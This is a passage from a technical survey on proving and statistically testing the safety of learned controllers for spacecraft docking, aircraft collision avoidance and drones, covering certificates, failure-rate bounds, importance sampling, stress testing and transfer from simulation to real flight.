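With this loop alone, Mandal and colleagues obtained a proof in only one of 25 runs. The goal and the unsafe region have simple descriptions, so the team then used a few lines of code to set $V$ to −10 for any goal state and 1.2 for any unsafe one. The third condition then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn $V$ for the remaining states. The verifier checks that each step either lowers $V$ enough or reaches the goal, and never ends in an unsafe state.

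This worked for starting squares that extended up to 3 meters either side of the target. To start from farther away, they chained certificates. The first controller brings the craft to the target from nearby. The second starts farther out and only has to bring the craft to a state where the first certificate is at most $\beta$, since the first proof covers the rest of the flight. Each further controller likewise only has to bring the craft to a state covered by the previous controller's proof.

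| Start, either side of the target | Certificate alone | With fixed values | Last stage of a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | Not needed |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | Not needed |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 11 m | Not tried | Not tried | 5 of 5 |

The chain for 11 meters has five stages, starting at 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 meters. Mandal and colleagues report that it takes a little over 5.7 hours, the sum of the fastest of five runs at each stage. An engineer could match that time by doing five runs in parallel at each stage and keeping the first to finish. Doing all 25 runs one after another would take about 85 hours, including three first-stage runs that hit the 12-hour limit.

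Chaining also requires the flight computer to evaluate the certificates, because the craft switches controllers when the next certificate's value falls to $\beta$. Each certificate is a network with two layers of 30 neurons. If a navigation error makes the computed value too low, the craft switches early, and the next controller takes over in a state that its proof does not cover.

### What the docking proof covers

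The result is a proof that a craft starting at rest anywhere in the starting square docks without breaking the speed limit. The proof also covers moving states where the certificate is at most $\beta$, but the paper does not give the size of that set. "Unsafe" means flying too fast or straying more than a meter outside the starting square. The goal is contact with the target, and the proof does not restrict the direction of approach or the craft's orientation.

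The proof applies to the state at each time step, assuming exact measurements, exact thrust and the idealized equations of relative motion. It does not cover the motion between steps, but this is a minor problem for this speed limit. The thrust is constant during a step, so the velocity changes almost in a straight line, and the speed cannot rise noticeably above the higher of its values at the start and end of the step. With one-second steps, the craft could exceed the limit between steps by less than a millimeter per second.

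The equations given to the verifier also have to be correct. The one-step formula printed in both docking papers contains errors. As written, it implies that one newton of thrust would add over 160 meters per second in a single step. These are probably misprints, but a reviewer should check the published code against the physics before accepting the proof.

The method may also not scale to larger problems. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that such loops become harder to run as the certificate, the policy or the number of state variables grows. This controller has 40 hidden neurons and four inputs, while docking in three dimensions with rotation usually takes 13 inputs. Even in two dimensions, reaching the benchmark's original 150 meters at two meters per stage would take 70 more stages.

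### Approaches that fell short

In their companion study, Mandal and colleagues tried to prove arrival without a learned certificate. They used $k$-induction, which proves that a property holds after $k$ steps from any state in a region. The property was that either the distance $|x|+|y|$ or the speed $|\dot x|+|\dot y|$ falls by at least a fixed amount. The speed cannot fall forever, so the craft must eventually move toward the target.

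They proved this for positions up to 25 meters on either side of the target and speeds up to 0.2 meters per second along each axis. The verifier needed 71 subregions and values of $k$ from 1 to 12. Half of the subregions took under two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and those near the target were the hardest to verify.

The property does not guarantee docking, because a craft can satisfy it forever while repeatedly swinging past the target, speeding up on the way in and slowing down on the way out. Mandal and colleagues note that a docking guarantee would also require a proof that a craft moving toward the target keeps getting closer, which they leave to future work.

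The original network, with 256 neurons per layer, failed even the weaker property in many regions. In one counterexample, the vehicle started almost at rest about 74 centimeters from the target and moved steadily away for many steps before turning back. The simplified network and new reward removed this detour.

Their reachability attempts failed. They could not find a forward sequence of sets that ended inside the goal, and they struggled to compute large enough sets of earlier states when working backward. They also divided the states into cells and recorded which cells the craft could reach from each one, but every cell had a path leading out of the analyzed region, and loops remained even when they used smaller cells.

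A similar grid had worked for HorizontalCAS, which only had to avoid collisions, so a loop of cells was harmless as long as none of them contained a collision. For docking, a loop means the craft might circle forever, so the proof fails even if no real flight could follow that loop. A certificate avoids this problem because its value has to fall at every step, so the craft cannot return to an earlier state.

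### Adding noise and thrust limits

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) extends docking proofs to several of the missing conditions, but for much simpler controllers. The thrust is a fixed matrix times the state, and the certificate is a quadratic function. A language model or a conventional search program generates candidate numbers for both, and a checker tests them in exact rational arithmetic, so it cannot miss a violation because of a rounding tolerance. For selected designs, the proof-checking language Lean also verifies the result.

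Their certificates also put an upper bound on docking time. From starts a little over a meter away, the best search methods typically guaranteed docking within 38 to 40 one-second steps. The two results are not directly comparable, because the original model, unlike Mandal and colleagues' task, has unlimited thrust, and its speed limit is much looser.

One experiment supports searching for the controller and proof together. When the search kept certified designs as starting points for new ones, 515 of 10,120 new proposals had a valid certificate. Without that rule, none did, and a later search found certificates for only 2 of 9,399 controllers. The later search also failed to certify a standard, well-behaved controller, so many of the rejected ones may have been safe. Still, an engineer who leaves the proof until the end may not find one.

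Jain and colleagues then tested the finished designs under less ideal conditions:

- **Measurement noise.** All the docking designs they tested kept a proof, but only for errors below about one millimeter in position and one millimeter per second in speed. At half the permitted noise, the guaranteed docking time rose by 5 to 110 percent.
- **Limited thrust.** Eleven of 12 docking designs kept a proof of arrival with thrusters limited to 0.2 meters per second squared along each axis. The proof that they obey the speed limit does not carry over.
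- **A target that maneuvers.** Some designs have a proof that the craft gets close to a target with weak thrusters, whatever the target does. But this proof gives the pursuing craft unlimited thrust.

The last result depends heavily on how the model treats a time step. The original model updates the position using the speed at the start of each step, so thrust affects the position only one step later. With a more accurate model, the guaranteed distance to the target grew by a factor of 2.9 to 4.7 for the six designs that had looked best, but by a factor of at most 1.55 for the other six. A search that optimizes a proven bound can therefore favor designs that depend on a simplification in the model.

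### More vehicles and random disturbances

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) uses the same kind of loop for groups of vehicles. Each vehicle has its own certificates, which depend on a limited number of neighbors, so the networks do not have to grow with the group. A new group with the same dynamics and the same pattern of neighbors can reuse the certificates without another proof. Zhou, Wu and Yang tested the method in simulation on four wheeled robots and on platoons of cars.

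They also cover the motion between time steps by requiring $V$ to fall faster than the basic proof needs. The extra margin is

$$\tfrac12T\,(L_VL_x+L_{\dot V})\,M+L_V\hat\epsilon$$

where $T$ is the time step, $M$ is the fastest rate at which the state can change, and the $L$ terms limit how abruptly the certificate, its rate of change and the motion can vary. Shorter steps shrink the first part. The second part allows for errors in a learned model of the motion, with $\hat\epsilon$ the largest error found. Zhou and colleagues measure that error only at points on a grid, so the guarantee needs a further argument that it is no larger between them.

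Training the controller along with the certificate can also enlarge the region that a proof covers. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) tests this on an inverted pendulum with a disturbance of up to 10 percent of its maximum torque. Training only the certificate enlarged the verified region by 32 percent, and training both enlarged it by 52 percent. For docking with more state variables, *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) uses neural networks to represent the states from which a craft can arrive safely. Such a learned set guarantees safe arrival only once someone has bounded the network's error.

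When disturbances have no maximum size, a certificate can bound the probability of failure instead of ruling failure out. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and certificate for motion with continuous random disturbances. If the certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state, and meets a condition on its average rate of change, the craft reaches its goal safely with probability at least $1-1/\beta$. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000 therefore requires the certificate to be at least 10,000 in every unsafe state. The bound holds only for the assumed disturbances, and a new wind pattern or a worn thruster can invalidate it. *VeRecycle* (2025) works out which guarantees from an existing probabilistic certificate still hold after the dynamics change.

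## Measuring how often a controller fails

Proofs and certificates need a small network and a model of the motion that a verifier can handle. A policy that works from camera images usually has neither, but an engineer can still run it through many simulated encounters and count the failures. This gives a failure rate for the encounters tested, so the source of those encounters matters a great deal.

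### Building and sampling an encounter model

For aircraft, simulated encounters usually come from an encounter model. Katz and colleagues describe how researchers built the models behind ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The researchers searched the tracks for close encounters, extracted the relevant variables, and fitted a Bayesian network, a probability model that records which variables depend on which. Aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster, for example, so drawing altitude and speed separately would produce some aircraft flying at airliner speeds near the ground.

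A model often has two such networks, one that samples the starting situation and one that samples each variable's next value based on the current values. The program applies the second network repeatedly until the encounter ends. If air traffic control is handling both aircraft, its instructions link their paths, so the model has to sample the paths together. For aircraft that fly by sight without such instructions, a simpler model samples each path separately and then combines them into an encounter. Researchers have made models for small drones, air ambulances, gliders and balloons. For new types of aircraft with too little data, they have to rely on expert judgment.

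The choice of encounters can change the failure rate more than the choice of controller. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces official figures for one version of ACAS X. That version's estimated probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1 in 5,700 on a set of 6 million encounters, 1 in 2,800 on a set of 75 million, and 1 in 53 on a set of 100,000. TCAS had a higher probability on all three sets, but by a factor of at most 2.2. Some sets also have a narrow purpose, such as one described in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) that tests only how a system protects a hovering aircraft.

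### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a controller fails with probability $p$ in each encounter, and a tester draws $n$ encounters independently. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To get a bound with 95 percent confidence, the tester asks how large $p$ could be before a clean result would have less than a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

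If the requirement allows one failure in a million encounters, the controller has to get through about 3 million without a failure. At one second of computing per encounter, that takes 35 days on one processor, or under an hour on a thousand.

A 95 percent confidence level means that a controller that fails more often than once in a million encounters has less than a 5 percent chance of passing the test. A controller that fails once in 10 million encounters is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3 million encounters and so not passing.

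A test with failures gives a bound in the same way. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule. If the controller fails $k$ times, the bound is the largest failure probability $p$ for which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures is still at least a chosen level, here 5 percent.

| Failures seen | Bound on $p$ | Encounters needed to show 1 in a million |
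|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

One failure in 3 million encounters raises the bound from 1 to about 1.6 in a million, so the controller doesn't meet its limit. The team should fix the number of encounters and the permitted failures before the test starts. Running another 1.7 million encounters after seeing the failure, in order to pass on the second row, would give the controller a second chance. A controller with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5.

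If the team instead repairs the policy, the count of clean encounters restarts from zero. Retraining changes the network's weights, which may change any of its commands, including those in encounters that the old version survived. The 3 million clean encounters are therefore evidence only about the old network. Adding a new safety filter or rounding the weights to fit a smaller flight computer also restarts the count. ACAS X went through 15 months of alternating tests and adjustments, and Katz and colleagues list the effort of rerunning the validation after each change as a difficulty. Developers can choose between settings using a statistical approximation of the simulator that needs less computation, but the final version still needs the full test.

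Estimating a failure rate takes more encounters than bounding it. The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures observed, so an error of 10 percent requires about 100 failures. For a rate near $10^{-r}$, that means $10^{r+2}$ encounters, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also states. Estimating a rate of one in a million would take 100 million encounters.

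### A delivery drone in 10,000 encounters

*DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) uses such counts to compare two hand-written rules for choosing an escape direction for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. The drone detects other aircraft at less than a kilometer, commits to a single sideways or vertical maneuver, and must stay within 30 meters of its planned path. One rule steers directly away from the point where the intruder is expected to pass. The other allows for the drone's poor estimate of distance and steers away from the whole plane in which the intruder is likely to be.

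Callari and colleagues flew each of 10,000 encounters with and without the maneuver, keeping the intruder's path the same. Using the same encounters for both rules also made the comparison much sharper, since only encounters with different outcomes count. In 56 encounters only the simpler rule led to a collision, and in 9 only the second did. These are the second rule's results:

| Intruder | Collisions without avoidance | Collisions with avoidance | Risk ratio | 95% upper limit |
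|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloons | 566 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Helicopters | 234 | 16 | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 12 | 10.2% | 16.5% |
| Ultralights | 62 | 5 | 8.1% | 17.0% |
| All | 980 | 34 | 3.5% | 4.6% |

The overall ratio looks much better than the ratio for any powered aircraft because balloons account for more than half of the collisions without avoidance. Without balloons, the overall ratio would be 8 percent. Callari and colleagues did not weight the aircraft types by how often a drone meets them, and they recommend using the separate ratios in other airspace. They also count only very close passes, within 7 meters horizontally and 3.5 meters vertically for powered aircraft, so the ratios cannot be compared directly with those for near mid-air collisions.

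Nine of the 34 collisions happened only because the drone maneuvered. The ranking of the rules also depends on the space available. When Callari and colleagues halved the vertical space to 15 meters, the second rule's ratio rose to 12.7 percent, while the simpler rule's was 8.8 percent. Lowering the drone's ceiling after the test would therefore invalidate the result, even if the controller's code stayed the same.

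### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of encounters by deliberately generating dangerous ones and then correcting for it. If an encounter $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the encounter model and $q(x)$ in the test, each failure counts with weight $w(x)=p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ is a failure}]$$

Suppose an intruder climbs suddenly in one encounter out of 10,000, and the controller fails only in a tenth of those cases. The true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so plain simulation would need about 10 million encounters to collect 100 failures. If the tester puts a sudden climb into half of the encounters, 2,000 are enough, because about 1,000 will contain a climb and about 100 of those will end in failure. Each failure is weighted by the true probability of a climb divided by its probability in the test, which is $0.0001/0.5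 = 0.0002$. The estimate is therefore $100\times0.0002/2{,}000$, or 1 in 100,000.

The method can give a very inaccurate estimate if the tester has overlooked another kind of failure. Suppose the same controller also fails in one out of 10,000 ordinary encounters, which makes the true rate 11 times higher. The test includes only 1,000 ordinary encounters, so it has a 90 percent chance of missing this kind of failure. In the other 10 percent of tests, a single such failure, with a weight of about 2, raises the estimate to roughly nine times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but most tests greatly underestimate the failure rate.

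The cross-entropy method chooses the test distribution automatically. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as an adaptive form of importance sampling. A program draws a batch of encounters, picks those that came closest to failure, and adjusts the distribution to produce more like them. After several rounds, failures are common enough to estimate their rate. But if the first near-failures all have the intruder below, the program may soon stop generating encounters with the intruder above.

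*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tests an aircraft collision avoidance system that has perfect knowledge of one intruder, whose vertical speed varies at random over 40 time steps. The paper estimates the true failure rate at 2.23 in 100,000 from 10 million plain simulations. It then gives each of four estimation methods 50,000 simulations and repeats the test ten times.

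| Method | Average error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | +30% | 54% |
| Cross-entropy method | −18% | 26% |
| Importance sampling with a learned policy | −91% | 91% |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | −5% | 18% |

At this failure rate, 50,000 plain simulations contain about one failure on average, and a third of sets that size contain none, so the large errors in the first row are expected. The cross-entropy method concentrated on intruders below the aircraft. The learned sampler did much worse, and its average estimate was less than a tenth of the true failure rate. Delecki and colleagues' method chooses each disturbance according to the current situation, and it found failures with intruders both above and below the aircraft. The reference value comes from only about 220 failures and is uncertain by about 7 percent, so the test can't distinguish an average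 error of 5 percent from a smaller one.

These estimates carry no guarantee. Dietrich and colleagues prove an upper bound for importance sampling that holds at a chosen confidence level. They keep a share of ordinary encounters in the test, which limits the largest possible weight $W$. At 95 percent confidence, one term of their bound is about $8.6\,W/N$, and $W$ is always above 1, so the method cannot give a tighter bound than the $3/N$ from a plain test of $N$ encounters with no failures. With $W=2$, showing that the failure rate is at most one in a million would take at least 17 million encounters. The bound is more useful for more common failures. For a simulated quadrotor that left its height limits in about 1.37 percent of flights, a million samples gave a bound of 1.38 percent, compared with 1.43 percent from plain sampling.

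### Searching for the most likely failure

An engineer who wants to repair a controller needs examples of failures more than an estimate of their rate. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to find them. The learner plays against the controller by choosing the disturbances $x_t$, such as the other pilot's turns and climbs, in each state $s_t$. Lee and colleagues look for the sequence that solves

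$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to a failure at time }T$$

The probability matters because some failures are always possible. If a pilot dives at another aircraft in the last second, no avoidance system can help, and the engineer learns little from the example. The learner's reward is the logarithm of each disturbance's probability, plus a bonus for reaching a failure. If the encounter ends safely, the learner receives a penalty proportional to the miss distance, so a near miss scores higher than a wide pass.

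Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, which they had only as compiled programs. They searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. With plain simulation and the same computing time, they found none. Several failures began when the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first instruction, so the pilot started to climb from below the other aircraft.

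With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 situations. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and then the same instruction, so none gained vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the method also found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where random testing found none.

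The 18 percent is the success rate of the search and gives almost no information about how often ACAS X fails. A later prototype had a near mid-air collision in only 1 in 5,700 encounters from the same model. The other 82 situations can't be counted as safe because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a search that finds nothing may have missed a failure. They also give each failure a likelihood, but it is a probability density for one exact sequence of maneuvers. These densities can be used to rank failures but can't be added up into a failure rate.

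The search also exploits anything unrealistic in the simulator. The simulator had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. It did not model how early traffic warnings make real pilots more careful, so some of the sudden maneuvers the search found are even less likely in reality than in the model.

### Proving a bound on the failure probability

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) combines network verification with probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of reaching a bad state in a model with random transitions. The method does not use sampling.

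1. As in the forward analysis of VerticalCAS, divide the states into cells and use a verifier to find the set $A_c$ of commands possible in each cell $c$. Split cells that allow several commands, down to a minimum size.

2. Give every cell that overlaps a near mid-air collision a probability of 1.

3. Work backward in time through the other cells, always assuming the worst command and the worst cell that each random outcome could lead to:

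$$P(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\sum_i p_i\max_{c'\in C_i(c,a)}P(c')$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, such as a strong or a weak response by the pilot, and $C_i(c,a)$ contains every cell the aircraft could then reach. Suppose the network might command a climb or a descent in some cell. A climb has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the highest bounds among the cells they could lead to are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. Weighting these bounds by the probabilities and adding them gives 0.065. If a descent gives 0.03, the cell's bound is the larger value, 0.065, even if the network commands a climb in only one corner of the cell.

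These worst-case assumptions accumulate. In a simplified version with a fixed intruder speed, the first upper bound on the probability of failure 40 seconds before the conflict was 1, which is true of any controller. Splitting the cells where the result was most sensitive lowered the bound to 0.027.

Katz and colleagues proved that, with the complete VerticalCAS networks, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from every covered state 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending steeply, with the intruder about 660 feet below. From level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

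A bound of 6 percent is far above any failure rate a regulator would accept, but it covers only encounters in which the aircraft lose horizontal separation. If that happened in one encounter out of 100, the bound over all encounters would be about 6 in 10,000. Unlike a test score, the bound holds for every mix of starting altitudes and vertical speeds in the covered range.

The proven bound depends on the probabilities the model assumes for what happens next. While an instruction to climb or descend is active, the model gives the aircraft a 20 percent chance each second of accelerating the wrong way. That seems pessimistic, but the model treats each second as independent, so the chance of five wrong seconds in a row is only about 1 in 3,000. A real pilot who misreads an instruction is likely to keep doing the wrong thing. The model also assumes a response delay of only one second, while simulations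 of airliners usually assume five. With more realistic pilot behavior, the true probability could therefore exceed the proven bound.

### How a good test result can mislead

Real test programs can easily break the assumptions behind the $3/n$ rule.

**The test encounters may not match those in service.** If no kind of encounter is more than five times as common in service as in the test, the real failure rate is at most five times the rate under test conditions. No such limit can be calculated if the test leaves out a kind of encounter that occurs in service. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) warns that encounters meant to trigger last-moment avoidance may be unsuitable for testing a system that tries to keep aircraft well apart from the start.

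**The test cases may be correlated.** Suppose a tester makes 3 million encounters by varying the wind and sensor noise on 3,000 recorded paths. If the path alone decides whether the controller fails, this amounts to only 3,000 tests, and finding no failures shows a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. When Lee and colleagues searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not, they found 28 failures from only 10 starting situations. Satellite data are also correlated. The European Space Agency's competition dataset contains 14 times as many messages as conjunctions, and successive messages about one conjunction are not separate tests.

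**The team may have tuned the controller on the test.** Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each fail once in a million encounters, and tests each one on its own set of 3 million. Each policy has a 5 percent chance of finishing without a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. The team can correct for this by requiring 6 million encounters without a failure from every policy, but it usually takes fewer encounters to pick the best policy on one set and test only that policy on a fresh one. Reusing a fixed set is worse, because the developers can repair each failure they see until none are left, and a perfect score is then weak evidence about other encounters.

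**The training and test simulators may share an error.** A policy trained in a simulator where thrusters respond instantly will also do well in a test that assumes the same, even if the real thruster lags. Simulating more encounters narrows the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate but doesn't correct this error. Suppose one real encounter in 1,000 involves a wrong transponder altitude, the simulator never produces one, and the controller fails in a tenth of these cases. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if the controller never fails in 3 million simulated encounters.

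Flight tests can expose such errors, but they are far too few to measure a low failure rate. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns, according to the review by Katz and colleagues. Even if the encounters had been chosen at random and the system had never failed, they would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 1 percent. The team used the flights mainly to find problems and to check the simulator's predictions against the real aircraft.

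## From the simulator to real flight

A simulator and a proof are both based on a model of the craft, with a particular mass, thrusters and sensors. The real craft differs from that model on its first flight, and differs more as it burns fuel and its parts wear. Each difference undermines the guarantees that depend on that part of the model being accurate.

| What changes | Guarantee that lapses | Example |
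|---|---|---|
| Mass, thrust or drag | Filters, closed-loop proofs and certificates that rely on a certain acceleration | With 3 kg of extra load, a 12 kg craft needs 25% more distance to stop |
| Delay | The same ones, if they assume that commands act at once | At 10 m/s, a drone flies 2 m during a delay of 0.2 s |
| Sensor noise and dropouts | Filters and proofs that assume the true state, or a limit on the error | Jain and colleagues' docking proofs tolerate position errors of about 1 mm |
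| Stale orbit data | A limit on the calculated probability of collision | An unnoticed speed change of 1 mm/s along the orbit shifts a satellite by about 260 m in a day |
| Damaged actuators | The condition that a safe command always exists | A craft with a dead braking thruster cannot carry out the filter's correction |
| Other craft that maneuver | Proofs that fix the other craft's path | Bak and Tran's proof for fast drones assumes an intruder that flies straight |

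Any of these changes can also invalidate a measured failure rate or an expected-cost limit. An open-loop property still holds after any of them, but the network may receive the wrong input, or the thrusters may not deliver what it commands.

### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomization means varying the simulator during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact set of physics. If $\varphi$ stands for the uncertain quantities, such as mass, drag and delay, and the designer draws them from a distribution $p$, training looks for

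$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim p}\big[J_\varphi(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_\varphi(\pi)$ is the expected return in the simulator with those values. Mestres and colleagues prepared their obstacle-avoiding drone for real flight this way.

Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, used it for Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimeters wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. They did not know whether the robot would carry a payload in the test, so they varied the robot's mass in training. Training ran in 10,000 parallel simulators and followed a curriculum of 22 levels. It began with a single goal half a meter away and the normal mass of 9.09 kilograms. By the last level, the goals varied widely and the mass varied by up to 1.5 kilograms either way.

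They then tested three policies in the same simulator. An attempt succeeded if the robot came within 10 centimeters and 20 degrees of its goal.

| Policy | Normal mass | Mass ±2 kg | Mass ±9.09 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 9.8% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Curriculum, later flown in space | 92.0% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Curriculum with much wider mass range | 95.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

The second policy performed almost as well even far outside the range of masses it had trained on, but it is unclear whether randomizing the mass made it robust. The policy without a curriculum was trained on only one mass, and its success rate also barely changed with mass, though it was very low throughout. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the same curriculum with a fixed mass, which would have separated the effect of the curriculum from that of randomization.

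Even when randomization works, it improves only average performance over the distribution the designer chose. The real craft has one mass, so a policy that fails in 1 percent of simulated flights might fail in every real flight if that mass falls in the 1 percent of the range where the policy fails. A robust Markov decision process would instead optimize for the worst model in a set, but Lu and colleagues found no explicit use of one in the spacecraft applications they compared. They also describe a study of atmospheric re-entry in which randomization helped across the sampled dynamics, while a hybrid of learned and conventional control did better outside them.

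### Learning the disturbance during the flight

A safety filter has the opposite problem. It needs a limit on the disturbance, and a limit wide enough for the worst moment of a flight makes the filter too cautious the rest of the time. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, tried to learn the limit in flight. They flew a Crazyflie, the quadcopter Mestres and colleagues also used, through a model canyon. As the canyon narrowed, air from the rotors bounced off the walls and pushed the drone around more and more.

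The program repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The learned policy proposes a total thrust and two tilt angles.

2. The program compares the drone's recent motion with the prediction of a simple model $f$. The difference is the disturbance,
$$w_t=x_{t+1}-f(x_t,u_t,0)$$
where $x$ is the position and velocity and $u$ is the command.

3. A linear regression, which keeps training during the flight, uses recent states, commands and disturbances to predict the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the disturbance over the next few steps. The program takes $\mu\pm3\sigma$ as its limits.

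4. Reachability analysis computes every state the drone could reach with the proposed command and any disturbance within those limits. To do this fast enough, the program uses a linear model and represents the sets as zonotopes, symmetric flat-sided shapes that a computer can add together cheaply.

5. The command goes through if none of those states touches a wall and the drone could get back from all of them to where it is now. Otherwise a conventional controller, a linear quadratic regulator, takes over for that step, and the policy skips its training update.

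To see why the limits matter, suppose the drone is 6 centimeters from a wall and drifting toward it at 10 centimeters per second, and the program predicts its motion half a second ahead. The drift alone will carry it 5 centimeters. If the disturbance could add 0.5 meters per second squared, it might move the drone another 6 centimeters, so the check rejects the command. If the learned limit is 0.05 meters per second squared, the disturbance adds less than a centimeter and the command passes. A real gust of 0.2 meters per second squared would then carry the drone into the wall unless a later check caught the problem in time.

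Hadjiloizou and colleagues made five flights with learned limits and five with fixed worst-case limits. In the canyon, the check approved an average of 63.1 percent of the policy's commands with learned limits and 25.0 percent with fixed ones. The learned limits thus gave the policy more practice, which was the aim. These approval rates do not measure how often the drone would hit a wall.

Learned limits also support a weaker safety claim than fixed ones. If the model is right, the drone is safe for every disturbance within the fixed limits, but with learned limits it is safe only if the next disturbance resembles the recent ones. Even when its distribution is predicted perfectly, a Gaussian disturbance leaves the three-sigma band about once in 370 samples, or every seven seconds at the 50 steps per second used here. One such sample is usually harmless, because the analysis assumes the worst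 disturbance at every step. A lasting change is more dangerous, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues say their method does not cover a person suddenly pushing the drone. An engineer who needs the stronger claim could also require that the backup controller can still recover under the fixed limits, though this would cause more interventions.

Other conditions also made the flights easier. Cameras around the room measured the drone's position, a separate computer did the calculations, and the goal moved forward only 5 centimeters at a time, at most once every ten seconds. The policy was trained to imitate the conventional controller, since its training loss was the difference between their commands. The flights are therefore better evidence for the safety check than for reinforcement learning.

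### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

An alternative to adapting is to monitor the craft for signs that it has left its training conditions. A monitor might compare the policy's inputs with those in the training data, or the craft's motion with a prediction, and switch to a simpler controller when the difference gets too large.

Such a monitor can have a guaranteed maximum rate of false alarms. If the threshold is the largest error in 999 independent normal flights, another normal flight has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it. There is no comparable limit for missed alarms, because nobody has data on unanticipated conditions. For example, if a thruster weakens, every input may stay within its familiar range until the craft is too close to stop.

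Some controllers are designed to identify the fault itself. Lu and colleagues describe several that estimate how much torque a satellite's actuators have lost and pass the estimate to the policy. This helps with the kinds of damage the estimator was built to detect, but no estimate can help if the remaining actuators are too weak to carry out any safe command.

### Two controllers tested in space

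A monitor of this kind intervened when the Astrobee policy flew on the space station on May 27, 2025. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight maneuvers in about seven minutes: an undocking, two rotations, a half-meter move, two approaches to the dock and two docking attempts. The first docking attempt failed when the robot's position error exceeded a preset limit and the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

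The US Naval Research Laboratory, which ran the experiment, described the results more favorably. Its news release, Winget (2025), *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space*, reports that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" during a five-minute window. Chapin and colleagues' list of individual maneuvers is better evidence than the news release.

The researchers could not determine why the docking failed, but suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The standard controller, which served as the fallback, uses the same estimate, so a larger error could have made it fail too. Holding still was a safe response inside the station, but a craft inspecting a satellite needs working thrusters and good navigation to hold its position, and staying on course does not help a satellite that is about to hit debris.

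One failure in eight maneuvers is roughly what the simulator predicted. At a success rate of 92 percent per maneuver, the chance of at least one failure in eight is 49 percent. But eight maneuvers are far too few to confirm that rate. If the maneuvers were independent, a true failure rate as high as 47 percent would still be consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence. In a simulated undocking before the flight, the standard controller ended closer to its goal and kept its orientation better than the learned one.

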